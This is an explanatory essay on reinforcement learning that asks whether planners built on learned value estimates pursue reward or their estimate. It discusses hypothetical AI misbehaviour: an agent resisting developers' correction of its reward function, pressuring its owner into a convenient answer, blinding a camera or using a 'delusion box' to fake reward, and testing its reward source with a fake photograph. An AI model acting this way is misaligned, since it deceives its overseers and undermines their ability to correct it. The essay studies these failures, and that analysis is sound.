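# Does a planner that maximizes a learned value estimate pursue reward?

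## Rewards, value estimates and planners

A chess program can choose its moves by simulating the game a few moves ahead and running a trained network on each position it reaches. The network outputs a number that estimates how the game will end, and the program plays the move that leads to the best estimates. DeepMind's AlphaZero works in roughly this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training it on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no knowledge beyond the rules. In a 100-game chess match, it did not lose a game to Stockfish, then the reigning champion among chess engines.

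A program like this uses wins directly only in lines of play that run to the end of the game. Everywhere else, it moves toward positions with a high value estimate, which comes from a network that learned from earlier games which positions tend to come before a win. As long as the network is right, describing the program as pursuing wins and describing it as pursuing high estimates predict the same moves. But if the network rates a certain kind of drawn position as nearly won, the program will steer into draws, and may pass up a real win to get there.

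"Trying" and "pursuing" are loose words for software, but they can be given a testable meaning. A program pursues something if its choices keep leading to that thing even when it no longer occurs with whatever usually accompanies it. Positions where the move with the highest estimate differs from the move most likely to win would show which of the two the chess program pursues.

Programs of this kind come out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to make sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent in some state takes an action and arrives in a new state. The training process assigns a number, called the reward, to what the agent did and uses it to update the agent. In chess the reward can be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the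 game. In a video game it can be the points scored at each moment.

The return is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29.

A policy is a learned mapping from situations to actions. Many designs pair the policy, then called the actor, with a critic, a network or part of one that predicts the return from a given state or plan. This prediction is the value estimate. *λ-AC* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of a state's value: the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows a particular policy. The value therefore depends on what the agent does next, so the same chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner.

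A reward model predicts the reward itself, without counting any later rewards. Developers need one when no rule can compute the reward. For instance, nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so companies that train chatbots fit a network to human judgements and use its output as the reward. The planner is the procedure that generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and picks the one with the highest score. It can be a short piece of ordinary code that gets its scores from learned networks but has no learned parts of its own.

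### How a critic learns

The simplest way to train a critic is to wait. The agent plays on from state s until the task ends, adds up the discounted rewards and moves its estimate for s toward the total. The trouble, as Murphy explains, is that such totals vary widely from one run to the next, because each one sums the results of many chance events, and that the agent learns nothing until the run is over. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after a single step:

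new V(s) = V(s) + η · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

The agent moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward r on the way. The learning rate η sets how much one experience can change the estimate.

For example, a warehouse robot's critic might assign its current position a value V(s) of 5.0. The robot moves, collects a reward of 1 and reaches a position with an estimated value of 6.0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the update target is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4, which is 1.4 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises V(s) by a tenth of that difference, to 5.14.

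The environment supplied 1.0 of the 6.4 in that target. The other 5.4 is the critic's own estimate for the next position, discounted by one step. This is called bootstrapping, and Murphy describes the target as "defined by the value function estimate itself". If the next position was really worth 2.0, the target should have been 2.8, and the update should have lowered the estimate to 4.78 instead of raising it.

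Further experience can correct such errors. The critic also updates its estimate for s′ based on what follows s′, so the effect of real rewards spreads back along the path one step at a time. If the critic keeps a separate table entry for each state, its estimates provably converge to the correct values under suitable conditions. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the estimates can diverge.

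Engineers design around this problem. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version of Dreamer, an agent that learns a simulation of its surroundings and practises inside it. Because the critic's targets depend on its own predictions, they keep its predictions close to those of a slow-moving average of its past weights. They also noticed that a reward predictor and a critic with random starting weights could predict large rewards before the agent had learned anything, which delayed learning. They therefore set the output weights of both to zero at the start.

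A value estimate can be trained without bootstrapping, as AlphaZero's is. Silver and colleagues train it on the results of finished games, so every target is a real outcome. That outcome still depends on how both sides played after the position, and the network's estimates for positions outside its training data are still guesses.

### Scoring a plan

A planner that has a critic need not simulate a task to its end. It can add up the rewards it expects over a limited number of steps and let the critic stand in for the rest. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, a study of robot control, write the score in this form:

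score of a plan = Σ (t = 0 to H−1) γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) + γ^H · V(s_H)

The plan is the action sequence a_0 to a_(H−1), and s_t is the state the planner predicts after t steps. H is the search depth, the number of steps the planner simulates before it uses the value estimate. The last term is the leaf evaluation, the value estimate for the state where the simulation stops. If the outcome of an action is uncertain, the planner averages the score over the possible outcomes.

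That last term can change which plan the planner picks. For example, let H = 2 and γ = 0.9. Plan A gives a reward of 1 at each of two steps and ends in a state with an estimated value of 2, for a score of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Plan B gives no reward in the simulated steps but ends in a state with an estimated value of 5, for a score of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the planner picks B. If the true value of B's final state is 4, B's correct score is 3.24 and the planner has chosen the worse plan.

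Designers choose γ and H. The rewards r can be exact, computed by fixed rules that the planner can consult while it plans, or they can come from a reward model. Voelcker and colleagues, for example, assume no access to the reward function and learn an approximation. The states s_t can come from a perfect simulator, such as the rules of chess, or from a learned model of the environment. V is nearly always learned, because knowing it exactly would mean having already solved the task. A designer can instead set V to zero everywhere, but the planner then ignores everything beyond its horizon.

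The share of the score that comes from V depends on the task and on H. Dreamer's imagined sequences run for 16 steps with a discount factor of 0.997. If a planner used those settings on a task that gives the same reward at every step forever, the first 16 steps would account for about 5 per cent of the discounted total, and the value estimate would have to supply the other 95 per cent.

An explicit r is also easier for a designer to change than V. Murphy points out that a designer can train a model of the environment without any rewards, then use it to plan for any reward function. V summarizes the rewards from its own training, so a new reward function requires a new V.

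*Value Summation* (2022) names two popular ways to score a plan: by its discounted rewards alone, or by its discounted rewards plus a terminal value, as above. It proposes a third, which sums discounted values along the whole plan, so the critic's estimates affect the score at every step. A planner can also lead the agent away from the behaviour its critic was trained on. In the design that Sikchi and colleagues study, the critic learns the values of a separate actor, but the planner chooses the robot's actions. They found that this mismatch could destabilize the critic's learning, and they addressed it by keeping the planner's choices close to the actor's.

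### Five designs

Reinforcement learning systems combine these parts in different ways. In the table, "decision time" is when the agent chooses an action in its actual environment, rather than in practice during training.

| Design | Planner at decision time? | Reward exact or learned? | Learned value estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | Either; only training uses it | Yes, for training the policy |
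| AIXI | Yes | Arrives with each observation; the agent predicts future rewards | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Exact | Yes |
| MuZero | Yes | Learned | Yes |
| Dreamer | No | Learned | Yes, for training the actor |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm for training a policy. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far any one update can change the policy. The critic provides that expectation during training, and the policy acts without the critic afterward.

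Computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer can run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. Its hypotheses predict the reward signal as well as the agent's other observations, and AIXI adds up the predicted rewards to its horizon instead of using a trained critic.

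AlphaZero is a simple case of the plan score if we ignore the opponent's replies and the search's averaging over many simulated lines. Rewards before the end of a game are zero and γ is 1, so the score for a line of play that stops before the end is V(s_H), the network's estimate. If the line reaches the end, the score is the true result under the rules of the game, and the network's estimate isn't used.

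MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that plans without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced AlphaZero's simulator with a network that predicts rewards, values and likely moves from a learned internal state. AlphaZero's search stops at a finished game and takes the result from the simulator. MuZero's search always uses the network's value, even for finished games, and a simulated line can continue past the end of the game. Apart from the discount factor, every quantity in MuZero's plan score comes from a learned network.

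Dreamer plans during training. Its learned model produces imagined sequences of states, a reward predictor and a critic score them, and the actor learns to choose actions that score well. When Dreamer acts in its environment, Hafner and colleagues sample from the actor "without lookahead planning". Murphy's term for this use of a model is background planning, in contrast to the decision-time planning of AlphaZero and MuZero. Dreamer's actor therefore relates to the learned estimates much as a PPO policy relates to reward, in that they shape it during training but it does not use them when it acts.

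### From the policy to the value estimate

The reinforcement argument starts from this difference between what trains a policy and what the policy does. Reward changes a policy's parameters so that the computations that led to reward become more likely to run again in similar situations. Those computations may be about anything that accompanied reward in training, such as clean dishes or captured pieces, and need not be about reward itself. A trained policy may therefore pursue clean dishes even when they bring no reward, and ignore reward that it could get without them.

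The argument that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal is open to dispute, and it is harder to make for a planner. A planner scores every plan it considers and picks the one with the highest score, so its code specifies what it maximizes. With exact rewards and a simulation that runs to the end of the task, it maximizes reward. In most working systems, however, a large part of the score is V, the learned value estimate. V is a network whose parameters are adjusted using reward, as a policy's are, so the same argument may apply to it. In the dishwashing robot, for example, V may have learned to respond to clean dishes or to the gleam of a wet plate, because either one went along with high returns.

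## The argument that a planner pursues its estimate and not the reward

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a critique of common reasoning about existential risk from AI, describes reward functions as tools for controlling parameter updates. Training with such a tool need not create a system that seeks reward. The argument behind this view concerns trained policies and runs as follows:

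1. Reward enters training only as an update. It changes the policy's parameters after the policy has acted, and the policy doesn't need it as an input in order to act.
2. Many different functions fit the same updates. If cleaning a plate always brings reward, a policy that aims at clean plates and a policy that aims at reward behave identically.
3. The trained policy therefore need not represent reward or pursue it.

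Suppose the owner of a dishwashing robot presses a button in a phone app whenever the robot puts a clean plate in the cupboard. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the press, which were about finding dirty plates, scrubbing them and opening the cupboard. None of them were about how to reach the phone. If the owner later leaves the phone within reach, this training has given the robot no particular tendency to grab it and press the button itself.

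One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce policies that pursue reward. But if reward always comes with clean plates, training selects just as strongly for clean plates. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it produced people who use contraception.

The objection is stronger when reward during training doesn't always match success at the task. For example, the owner may sometimes press the button for a plate that only looks clean. A policy that aims at presses would then collect more reward than one that aims at clean plates, at least if it can predict when the owner will press. Training would favour that policy, but only if the robot first shows some behaviour of this kind for the updates to strengthen. That depends on what the robot tries and on what its network can already compute when training begins.

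Convergence theorems support the view that a planner pursues reward, but for a robot that learns from experience they require conditions it could not safely meet. Some table-based algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return. Suppose grabbing the phone brought a reward of 100 and took 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, that plan would be worth about 12 at the start, more than a clean plate worth 10 now, so the algorithm would learn to send the robot to the phone. But algorithms that learn from experience have this guarantee only if they keep trying every action in every state, and a real robot that did so would soon damage the crockery and itself.

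The argument best fits model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and its 1992 forerunner REINFORCE. These methods use reward to adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. The argument does not apply to AIXI, which maximizes predicted reward by definition. Defenders of the argument do apply it to tree search that relies on learned evaluations of leaf nodes.

The original 2022 version of the argument does not account for a difficulty that language models create. Developers first train these models on text that includes discussion of rewards, graders and how to please them. The models may therefore already contain computations about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and the updates may strengthen them. Premise 2 still holds for such a model, but it no longer gives much reason to expect the model to pursue the task instead of the reward, and only experiments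 can show which it pursues.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

Opponents of the argument regard AlphaZero as a clear counterexample. Its search is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its choices approach perfect play as the search gets more time. Suppose AlphaZero can win a pawn, and its network therefore estimates the resulting position at +0.4, but the other side can then force checkmate in eight moves. With a shallow search, AlphaZero takes the pawn. A search that reaches the checkmate finds a result of −1 under the rules of chess, which passes back up the tree and overrides the estimate. If the search followed every line to the end of the game, the network's errors would not affect the choice of move.

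On this view, the network is only a cache, which stores results so the program doesn't have to compute them again. Adding a cache doesn't change what a program computes. The network makes mistakes, but more search and training eventually correct them.

The opponents also cite how Go and chess programs play. A program that is ahead will give up territory or pieces to make its win safer, and one that is behind will take large risks. Territory and captured pieces usually go along with winning, but a program that pursued them for their own sake would not play this way. The evidence is strongest for older Go programs, which scored a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and counting the wins. Their searches used the exact results of those games, whereas AlphaZero's preference for safe wins has to come largely through its network, which learned from the results of games and not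 from their margins. This preference shows that the network tracks winning better than it tracks territory in positions like those in training, but not what the program does in positions where the network is wrong about winning.

The comparison with a cache fails at the same point. If a cache has no stored result for an input, the program detects this and computes the result. A network returns a number for any position, even one unlike anything in its training, and the number itself doesn't show that it is a guess.

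"In time" can also mean a very long time. In a game with 30 legal moves in every position, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves. A program that checked a billion of these lines per second would need almost seven days to choose one move. Practical searches skip nearly all the lines, and AlphaZero uses its network to decide which ones to skip. An error in the network can therefore make the search skip the line that would have exposed the error.

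Long training doesn't guarantee convergence either. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) observe that superhuman play need not be perfect play. A program's victories over human champions are therefore poor evidence that its estimates have become exact. They study the gap between superhuman and perfect play in two small games where they can compare a program's play with the correct answer: Connect Four, which mathematicians have solved completely, and Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a grid and try not to take the poisoned corner.

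Defenders of the argument reply that the answer depends on where the optimization comes from. If most of it came from searching over exact results, they would agree that the system optimizes reward. But AlphaZero still plays very well with its search switched off, so much of its skill comes from the network.

This criterion is hard to apply because there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a program wins 90 of 100 games with both its network and its search, 40 with the network alone, 10 with the search alone and none with neither. If we start with the network, adding the search brings 50 extra wins, or 56 per cent of the 90. If we start with the search, it brings only 10 wins, or 11 per cent, and the network then adds 80.

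Whether a planner maximizes its estimate or the reward depends on the numbers it compares when it makes a decision. In the opening of a chess game, almost none of AlphaZero's simulated lines reach the end, so it chooses among learned estimates. A few moves before the end, most lines finish, so it chooses mainly among exact results. The same program can therefore maximize its estimate at move 5 and the reward at move 70.

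Outside games, a planner may never reach the second situation. No fixed rule can score a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope, so the planner has to rely on a trained network's estimate. There are good reasons to doubt that this estimate will converge to the right value, because the world changes while the agent learns, there are too many possible actions to try them all, and some actions can't be undone. If the dishwashing robot's critic wrongly gives a high value to putting antique china in the machine, the robot can correct the error from experience only after ruining some china. The robot may never correct the opposite error, giving a low value to a safe way of washing the china, because it may never try that way.

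Claims that the planner will converge on reward also tend to conflate more search with more training. More search would be enough for AlphaZero, even with a poor network, because the rules supply the true result at the end of each line, but it would not be enough for MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues cite a theorem that Monte Carlo tree search, which both programs use in some form, converges to optimal play, but the theorem assumes that the search receives true outcomes. MuZero's search receives only its own network's outputs, so more search brings it closer to the best plan according to that network. Only more training, with the right data, can make the network model the game more accurately.

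### Direct and amortized optimization

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "optimize" can refer to two different processes. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes them. A direct optimizer, such as tree search or AIXI, computes a solution for the current situation when it makes a decision. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to solutions in advance and then applies it. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the training computation is spread over many uses.

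With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to its problem. An amortized optimizer finds only the best guess its training data support, and more computing power will not help if the data do not contain the solution. Millidge accepts the reinforcement argument for amortized optimizers but rejects it for direct optimizers, whose target is reward.

Most planners that work well combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, uses learned networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search to choose between moves. Under Millidge's definitions, the critic, which is the network that evaluates positions, is one of the amortized methods, which "use reward functions only as a source of updates". So a planner of this type is a direct optimizer whose objective is largely amortized.

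The planner's search and its learned critic are poorly matched. Millidge points out that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas a learned function is reliable only near its training data. The search can therefore find plans that the critic was not trained on, and the planner will choose such a plan whenever the critic rates it highly.

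Some researchers instead expect capable planners to pursue reward, and to pursue it more closely as they become more capable, which would be more worrying for safety. They argue that a planner doesn't just repeat what worked before, as a habit does. It predicts the results of each option and picks the best, so better predictions should bring its choices closer to maximum reward. They explain cases where people sacrifice themselves as errors in adding up future reward.

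Greater capability brings a planner closer to reward only if its critic improves along with its model of the environment. A more accurate model lets the dishwashing robot predict more precisely which plates will end up wet, dry, clean or broken, but the critic still sets the value of each outcome. If the critic overrates wet plates, better predictions will make the robot more successful at producing wet plates.

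### Does the argument apply to the critic?

Premise 1 carries over to the critic, since reward has done its work on the critic's parameters before planning begins. But reward sets them in another way than it sets a policy's. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the update after taking action a in state s is

change in policy parameters = η · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here η is the learning rate, G is the return and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The last factor, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The return only determines how hard to push. A critic that learns from finished runs has the update

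change in critic parameters = η · (G − V(s)) · ∇V(s)

This update subtracts the critic's output from the return, so training stops changing the critic only when the two agree on average. If developers doubled every reward, the best policy would stay the same, but every correct value estimate would double. An accurate critic must therefore contain information about the size of the reward, which a policy doesn't need to perform perfectly.

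Premise 2 carries over in full. Suppose every clean plate in training was also shiny and led to a return of 10, while every dirty plate was dull and led to 0. Two simple critics fit these data perfectly:

| Plate | Return | Critic that responds to cleanliness | Critic that responds to shine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and shiny | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dirty and dull | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty but wet, so shiny | 0, but absent from training | 0 | 10 |

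With the critic in the last column, the planner may wet the plates and put them away. A single wet, dirty plate in the training data would have distinguished the two critics, because the one that responds to shine would have been wrong by 10. Training to predict reward removes a proxy only if the data include cases where the proxy and the reward differ.

The closer tie to reward can also make the critic's estimates diverge from what the owner wants. Suppose the owner looks only at the tops of the plates and rewards 1,000 of them, 20 of which have food stuck underneath. A critic that responds to real cleanliness is wrong by 10 on those 20 plates, while one that responds to how clean a plate looks from above is right every time, so training will favour the second. A policy would have to try skipping the undersides before reward could strengthen that behaviour, but the critic can learn the pattern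 from any plate in its training data that is dirty underneath, whatever the reason.

The conclusion about what a trained system pursues does not carry over directly to the critic. The critic doesn't choose anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether it cares about reward or prefers clean plates. It only estimates each plan's expected return, more or less accurately. It is sometimes also argued that a policy which pursues clean plates would avoid the reward button so that no update could change its aims. This argument doesn't carry over directly either, because a critic cannot avoid an update. A planner might, but only if its critic gave low scores to plans that led to one.

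For a planner, the argument supports the more modest conclusion that the learned part of its score may differ from the expected return, and that the planner follows the score when they differ.

### Where the chain of learned parts ends

If a policy need not come to pursue reward, and a value estimate need not match reward, the same argument may seem to repeat forever. Perhaps the planner doesn't pursue the estimate either, but something that merely correlated with high estimates.

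That last step fails for a hand-written planner. The argument relies on the fact that training doesn't settle what a learned component responds to outside its training data. A hand-written planner has no training. It is a few lines of code that compare scores and return the highest one, so the code fully specifies what it responds to. The argument therefore applies once to each learned component, but not to the planner.

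Suppose a planner writes answers to questions. People rate a set of sample answers. Developers fit a reward model to the ratings, then train a critic to predict, from an unfinished answer, the score the reward model will give the finished answer. The planner tries several continuations and keeps the one the critic scores highest. The reward model and the critic are both learned, so each can introduce a proxy.

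Suppose people would rate an answer 6 out of 10. The reward model gives it 7, because confident answers tended to get high ratings, and the critic predicts 8.5 from the answer's opening sentences. The planner therefore uses an estimate that is 2.5 too high, with 1.0 of the error coming from the reward model and 1.5 from the critic. In another case the two errors could have opposite signs and partly cancel.

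AlphaZero's chain is shorter, with only one learned component in the scoring. The part of the network that suggests moves is also learned, but it affects which plans the search considers, not what a finished game is worth. Such a chain starts from data or fixed rules. People's ratings may fail to express what they want, but that is a problem with the data, and applying the reinforcement argument again doesn't explain it.

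### Planners inside the policy and critics that defer

A policy can learn to plan internally, and we can't tell from the training method alone whether it has. Developers could train all of AlphaZero's parameters with an evolutionary method that keeps the best of many random variations and involves no planning. The trained program would still search through moves when it played. Similarly, a policy gradient method could in principle produce a network that simulates and compares options, even if nobody wrote a planner into it.

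Millidge considered this possible but thought that the networks of the time made it hard. Search needs many repeated steps, but those networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers. A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back as input. Millidge thought that prompting a model to reason step by step draws out a very basic form of planning.

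If a policy does plan internally, the chain has one more step at its end, because the internal planner needs a way to score its options, and training produces that too. The scores could predict reward, or they could respond to clean plates. Developers can't look up the scoring method in the code, and the planner may compare the scores only approximately. The reinforcement argument therefore applies here in its original form, and pointing to a fixed rule that picks the highest score doesn't answer it.

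A critic's estimates might also come to depend on the agent's description of itself. Suppose a future household robot has a sophisticated model of the world, including the robot and its goals, and a much simpler critic. The critic can't evaluate a long chain of reasoning, but it can use the model's prediction that "this plan serves my goals". If plans with that prediction have usually led to reward, training will cause the critic to assign the prediction a high value.

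For example, suppose the critic gives 3 points for clean plates and up to 5 points for how well a plan fits the robot's goals, as rated by the robot's model. Washing the plates scores 4, with 3 points for clean plates and 1 for a weak fit. The model describes the robot's goal as having no dirty dishes, so throwing the plates away and buying paper ones fits perfectly and scores 5. The planner throws the plates away because of how the model describes the goal, and the robot learned that description as part of predicting the world, not by predicting reward.

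The critic still scores thoughts about goals in the same way as thoughts about plates, and if throwing plates away brings no reward, the next updates will reduce the value of the label. But this correction arrives only after the robot has acted on such a plan and training has registered the result. It may come too late for a plan that the robot carries out once, or whose effects take years to appear. The case is still speculative, and it assumes a much more reflective system than AlphaZero or Dreamer.

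### Telling a mistake from a different goal

A planner that follows a wrong estimate could be pursuing reward under a mistaken belief, or it could be pursuing something else. It makes the same choice in both cases, but giving it access to exact reward would distinguish them. If it then changes its choice, the estimate was working as a belief about reward; otherwise, it was working as a goal.

The test is meant to show whether the planner uses exact reward when it decides, so researchers must keep the trained parameters fixed. If they let the system train on the new information, almost any learned component would eventually change, including a policy that had never represented reward.

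The planner in the earlier example picked plan B, which it scored at 4.05, over plan A, which it scored at 3.52. A's score was correct, but B's should have been 3.24. If researchers supply the correct scores, a planner that replaces its estimates with them switches to A. A planner that averages its estimates with the correct scores gives B 3.65 and still picks it. This second planner is partly sensitive to reward, and whether it switches can depend on the size of the error in its estimate.

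AlphaZero's search is designed to replace its network's estimate with the exact result whenever it reaches the end of a game, so the network's errors about unfinished games work as mistaken beliefs about the result. MuZero's search never uses exact results, so its estimate works as the goal when it chooses a move. Further training could correct that estimate, but the search would use the corrected value in the same way.

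For hand-written planners like these, the answer is clear from the code. The test is more useful for a network that may plan internally, where researchers would have to supply the exact reward in the input. The network might ignore this information because it pursues something else, or because it never learned to use such information. Researchers would first need to rule out the second explanation by showing that the network responds to similar facts in other decisions, such as being told that a cupboard is locked.

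Many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, have no exact reward to give the planner. The closest substitute is a slower, more careful judge, such as a group of experts who check every claim. If a planner drops an answer after learning that the experts rated it poorly, it puts their judgement, which may be wrong, ahead of its own estimate.

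## Pursuing what the estimate describes or pursuing a high estimate

A planner's code can specify that it picks the plan with the highest estimate without specifying how it treats plans that would change the estimator. "Maximizes its value estimate" can mean either of two decision rules. Under the outcome rule, the planner predicts each plan's outcome and scores it with its current estimator. Under the reading rule, the planner predicts what number the estimator will output after each plan has run, and picks the plan with the highest predicted number.

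outcome rule: pick the plan p that maximizes V_now(predicted outcome of p)

reading rule: pick the plan p that maximizes the predicted later output of V after p

The two rules usually agree. To see where they differ, suppose a robot's job is to make diamonds. A camera watches its vault, and an estimator has learned to output the number of diamonds inside. The robot considers three plans. Plan A makes 10 diamonds. Plan B blinds the camera, which makes the estimator output 100 from then on. Plan C fills the vault with glass gems, which the estimator scores as 50 diamonds.

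| Plan | Real diamonds | Score under the outcome rule | Score under the reading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: make diamonds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: blind the camera | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C: make glass gems | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The outcome rule picks plan C and the reading rule picks plan B, and neither plan makes any diamonds. Plan B scores 0 under the outcome rule because it is predicted to leave an empty vault and a blinded camera, and the present estimator assigns an empty vault a value of 0. A planner that uses the outcome rule therefore has no incentive for reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward or the estimate instead of doing the task. It still makes glass gems because the estimator it uses to judge outcomes is wrong about them, which is a case of misgeneralization.

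The two failures need different fixes. If developers train the estimator on enough examples of glass, its estimate for plan C drops to 0 and a planner that follows the outcome rule switches to A. A planner that follows the reading rule still picks B, no matter how accurate its estimator is about vaults, because B works by cutting the estimator off from the vault.

The usual plan score has the form of the outcome rule, since it applies the current V to the state the planner predicts after H steps. AIXI follows the reading rule for rewards, because it predicts and adds up the reward signal itself, whatever causes it.

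A planner following the outcome rule rejects plan B only if its model predicts the contents of the vault. If the model predicts camera images instead, the estimator's only input is the image from a blinded camera. It scores that image at 100, so the planner picks B while still following the outcome rule.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can control their own observations. They gave each of four idealized agents, all modelled on AIXI, a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

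The reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. It may not be certain that the box exists, however. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

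P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work brings an average reward r̄ of 0.5, the threshold is 67 per cent, and if r̄ is 0.9, it is 91 per cent. An agent that does well without the box has to be more certain that the box exists, but as long as r̄ is below 1, enough evidence will bring it to the threshold. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to find that evidence.

Their goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to fake, because it uses a fixed function of its own to compute whether it has reached its goal. Although the agent seems to follow the outcome rule, this function takes only observations as input, so the agent programs the box to show it the observations that would accompany success. The agent's scoring halves the value of success for each step of delay. If faking success takes 3 steps and achieving it takes 8, the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2^(3−8), or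 about 3 per cent, and may use it at lower values.

A third agent, which gains a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent's behaviour to human drug use, although many people turn down artificial pleasure. They also note that the agent is more dangerous than this comparison suggests, because it has to fake only the reward. It can leave all other observations unchanged and continue to reason about its surroundings.

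That matters in their second setting, where the environment can change the agent's code. In a simplified version, the agent's program can only be the original or a trivial replacement that earns no reward. The original program uses the box to receive a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent can gain more only by keeping that program running longer. The best reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. An agent that seizes its reward may therefore go on planning to keep others from taking it away.

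These agents have unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau argue for many of their results without fully proving them. The results show what an ideal planner would do with such a box, but they don't establish whether a trained system would find one.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning, used in the real world, can only define agents that aim to maximize expected reward, and that this aim doesn't match human goals. The claim about what these agents aim for fits AIXI, but according to the reinforcement argument it is false of trained policies. Dewey's alternative is an agent that has its own utility function and applies it to the whole history of its actions and observations. Pressing a reward button doesn't raise this agent's score unless its utility function counts button presses.

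Nobody can write down the right utility function for most tasks, so the agent can also be uncertain among several. *Value learners & wireheading* describes such an agent. ("Wireheading" is the usual name for seizing one's own reward signal.) The agent updates the probability of each candidate function as it gains experience, and it scores a possible future using the probabilities it would hold in that future.

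Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want diamonds or glass gems, with one point for each wanted item. It can make 10 diamonds or 50 gems. If it asks the owner and does as told, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30. It could also pressure the owner into saying "gems". If the robot's update rule counts every answer as true, the robot would then be certain that the owner wants gems. This plan scores 50, so the robot chooses it. If the rule counts a forced answer as uninformative, the odds stay even and the plan scores 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the robot asks without pressure.

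The design therefore needs an update rule that distinguishes evidence about the owner's wishes from evidence the robot has manufactured. With a poor rule, pressuring the owner is much like blinding the camera, because it changes how the robot will score the result without improving the result.

Bill Hibbard answers the delusion box problem by defining utility over the agent's model of its environment instead of its observations. The agent then has no reason to fake an observation, as long as its model represents that observation as fake. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

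This is a reasonable reply about plan B, since a robot with a good model would recognize that the plan leads to an empty vault. It doesn't help with plan C, because the utility function can score the gems as diamonds even if the model describes them correctly, down to the composition of the glass.

Designers can apply the same idea when the reward function is a piece of code. The planner uses its current reward function to judge every predicted future, including those in which someone has replaced that code. A plan to install a function that assigns 1,000 to an empty vault scores 0, because the current function assigns 0 to an empty vault. This works only if the planner can run the function on predicted states, rather than just receive rewards after it acts.

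However, an agent that judges the future by its current reward function may resist correction. Suppose the developers notice the glass gems and want to install a better function tomorrow. The robot predicts that it would make 10 diamonds with the new function and 50 glass gems with the current one. The current function scores these futures at 10 and 50, so the robot has a motive to stop the developers.

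Designers can remove this motive by having the planner assume that it will always act on its current function. Every plan then gets the same score with or without the update, so the robot has no reason to resist the update. But it will plan badly for the time after the update because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour, and it may, for example, buy glass today that it will never use.

### Finding out where the reward comes from

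Many planners have to learn what brings reward from the rewards they receive, because they don't start with a reward function they can inspect. This gives even a careful planner a reason to experiment with the reward signal.

Suppose the robot's reward each day is the number of diamonds the camera counts. The robot has always earned 10 a day and has 100 days left. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward depends on the diamonds in the vault, and that it depends on the number the camera sends. The robot could find out which is correct by holding a photograph of 100 diamonds in front of the lens for a day.

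If reward depends on the vault, the robot loses one day's work and earns 990 in total instead of 1,000. If it depends on the camera, the robot can leave the photograph in place and earn 10,000. Even if the robot gives the camera hypothesis only a 1 per cent probability, the trial's expected total is 0.99 × 990 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 1,080. The trial is worthwhile at any probability above roughly 0.11 per cent. The trial will succeed because the reward does come from the camera's count.

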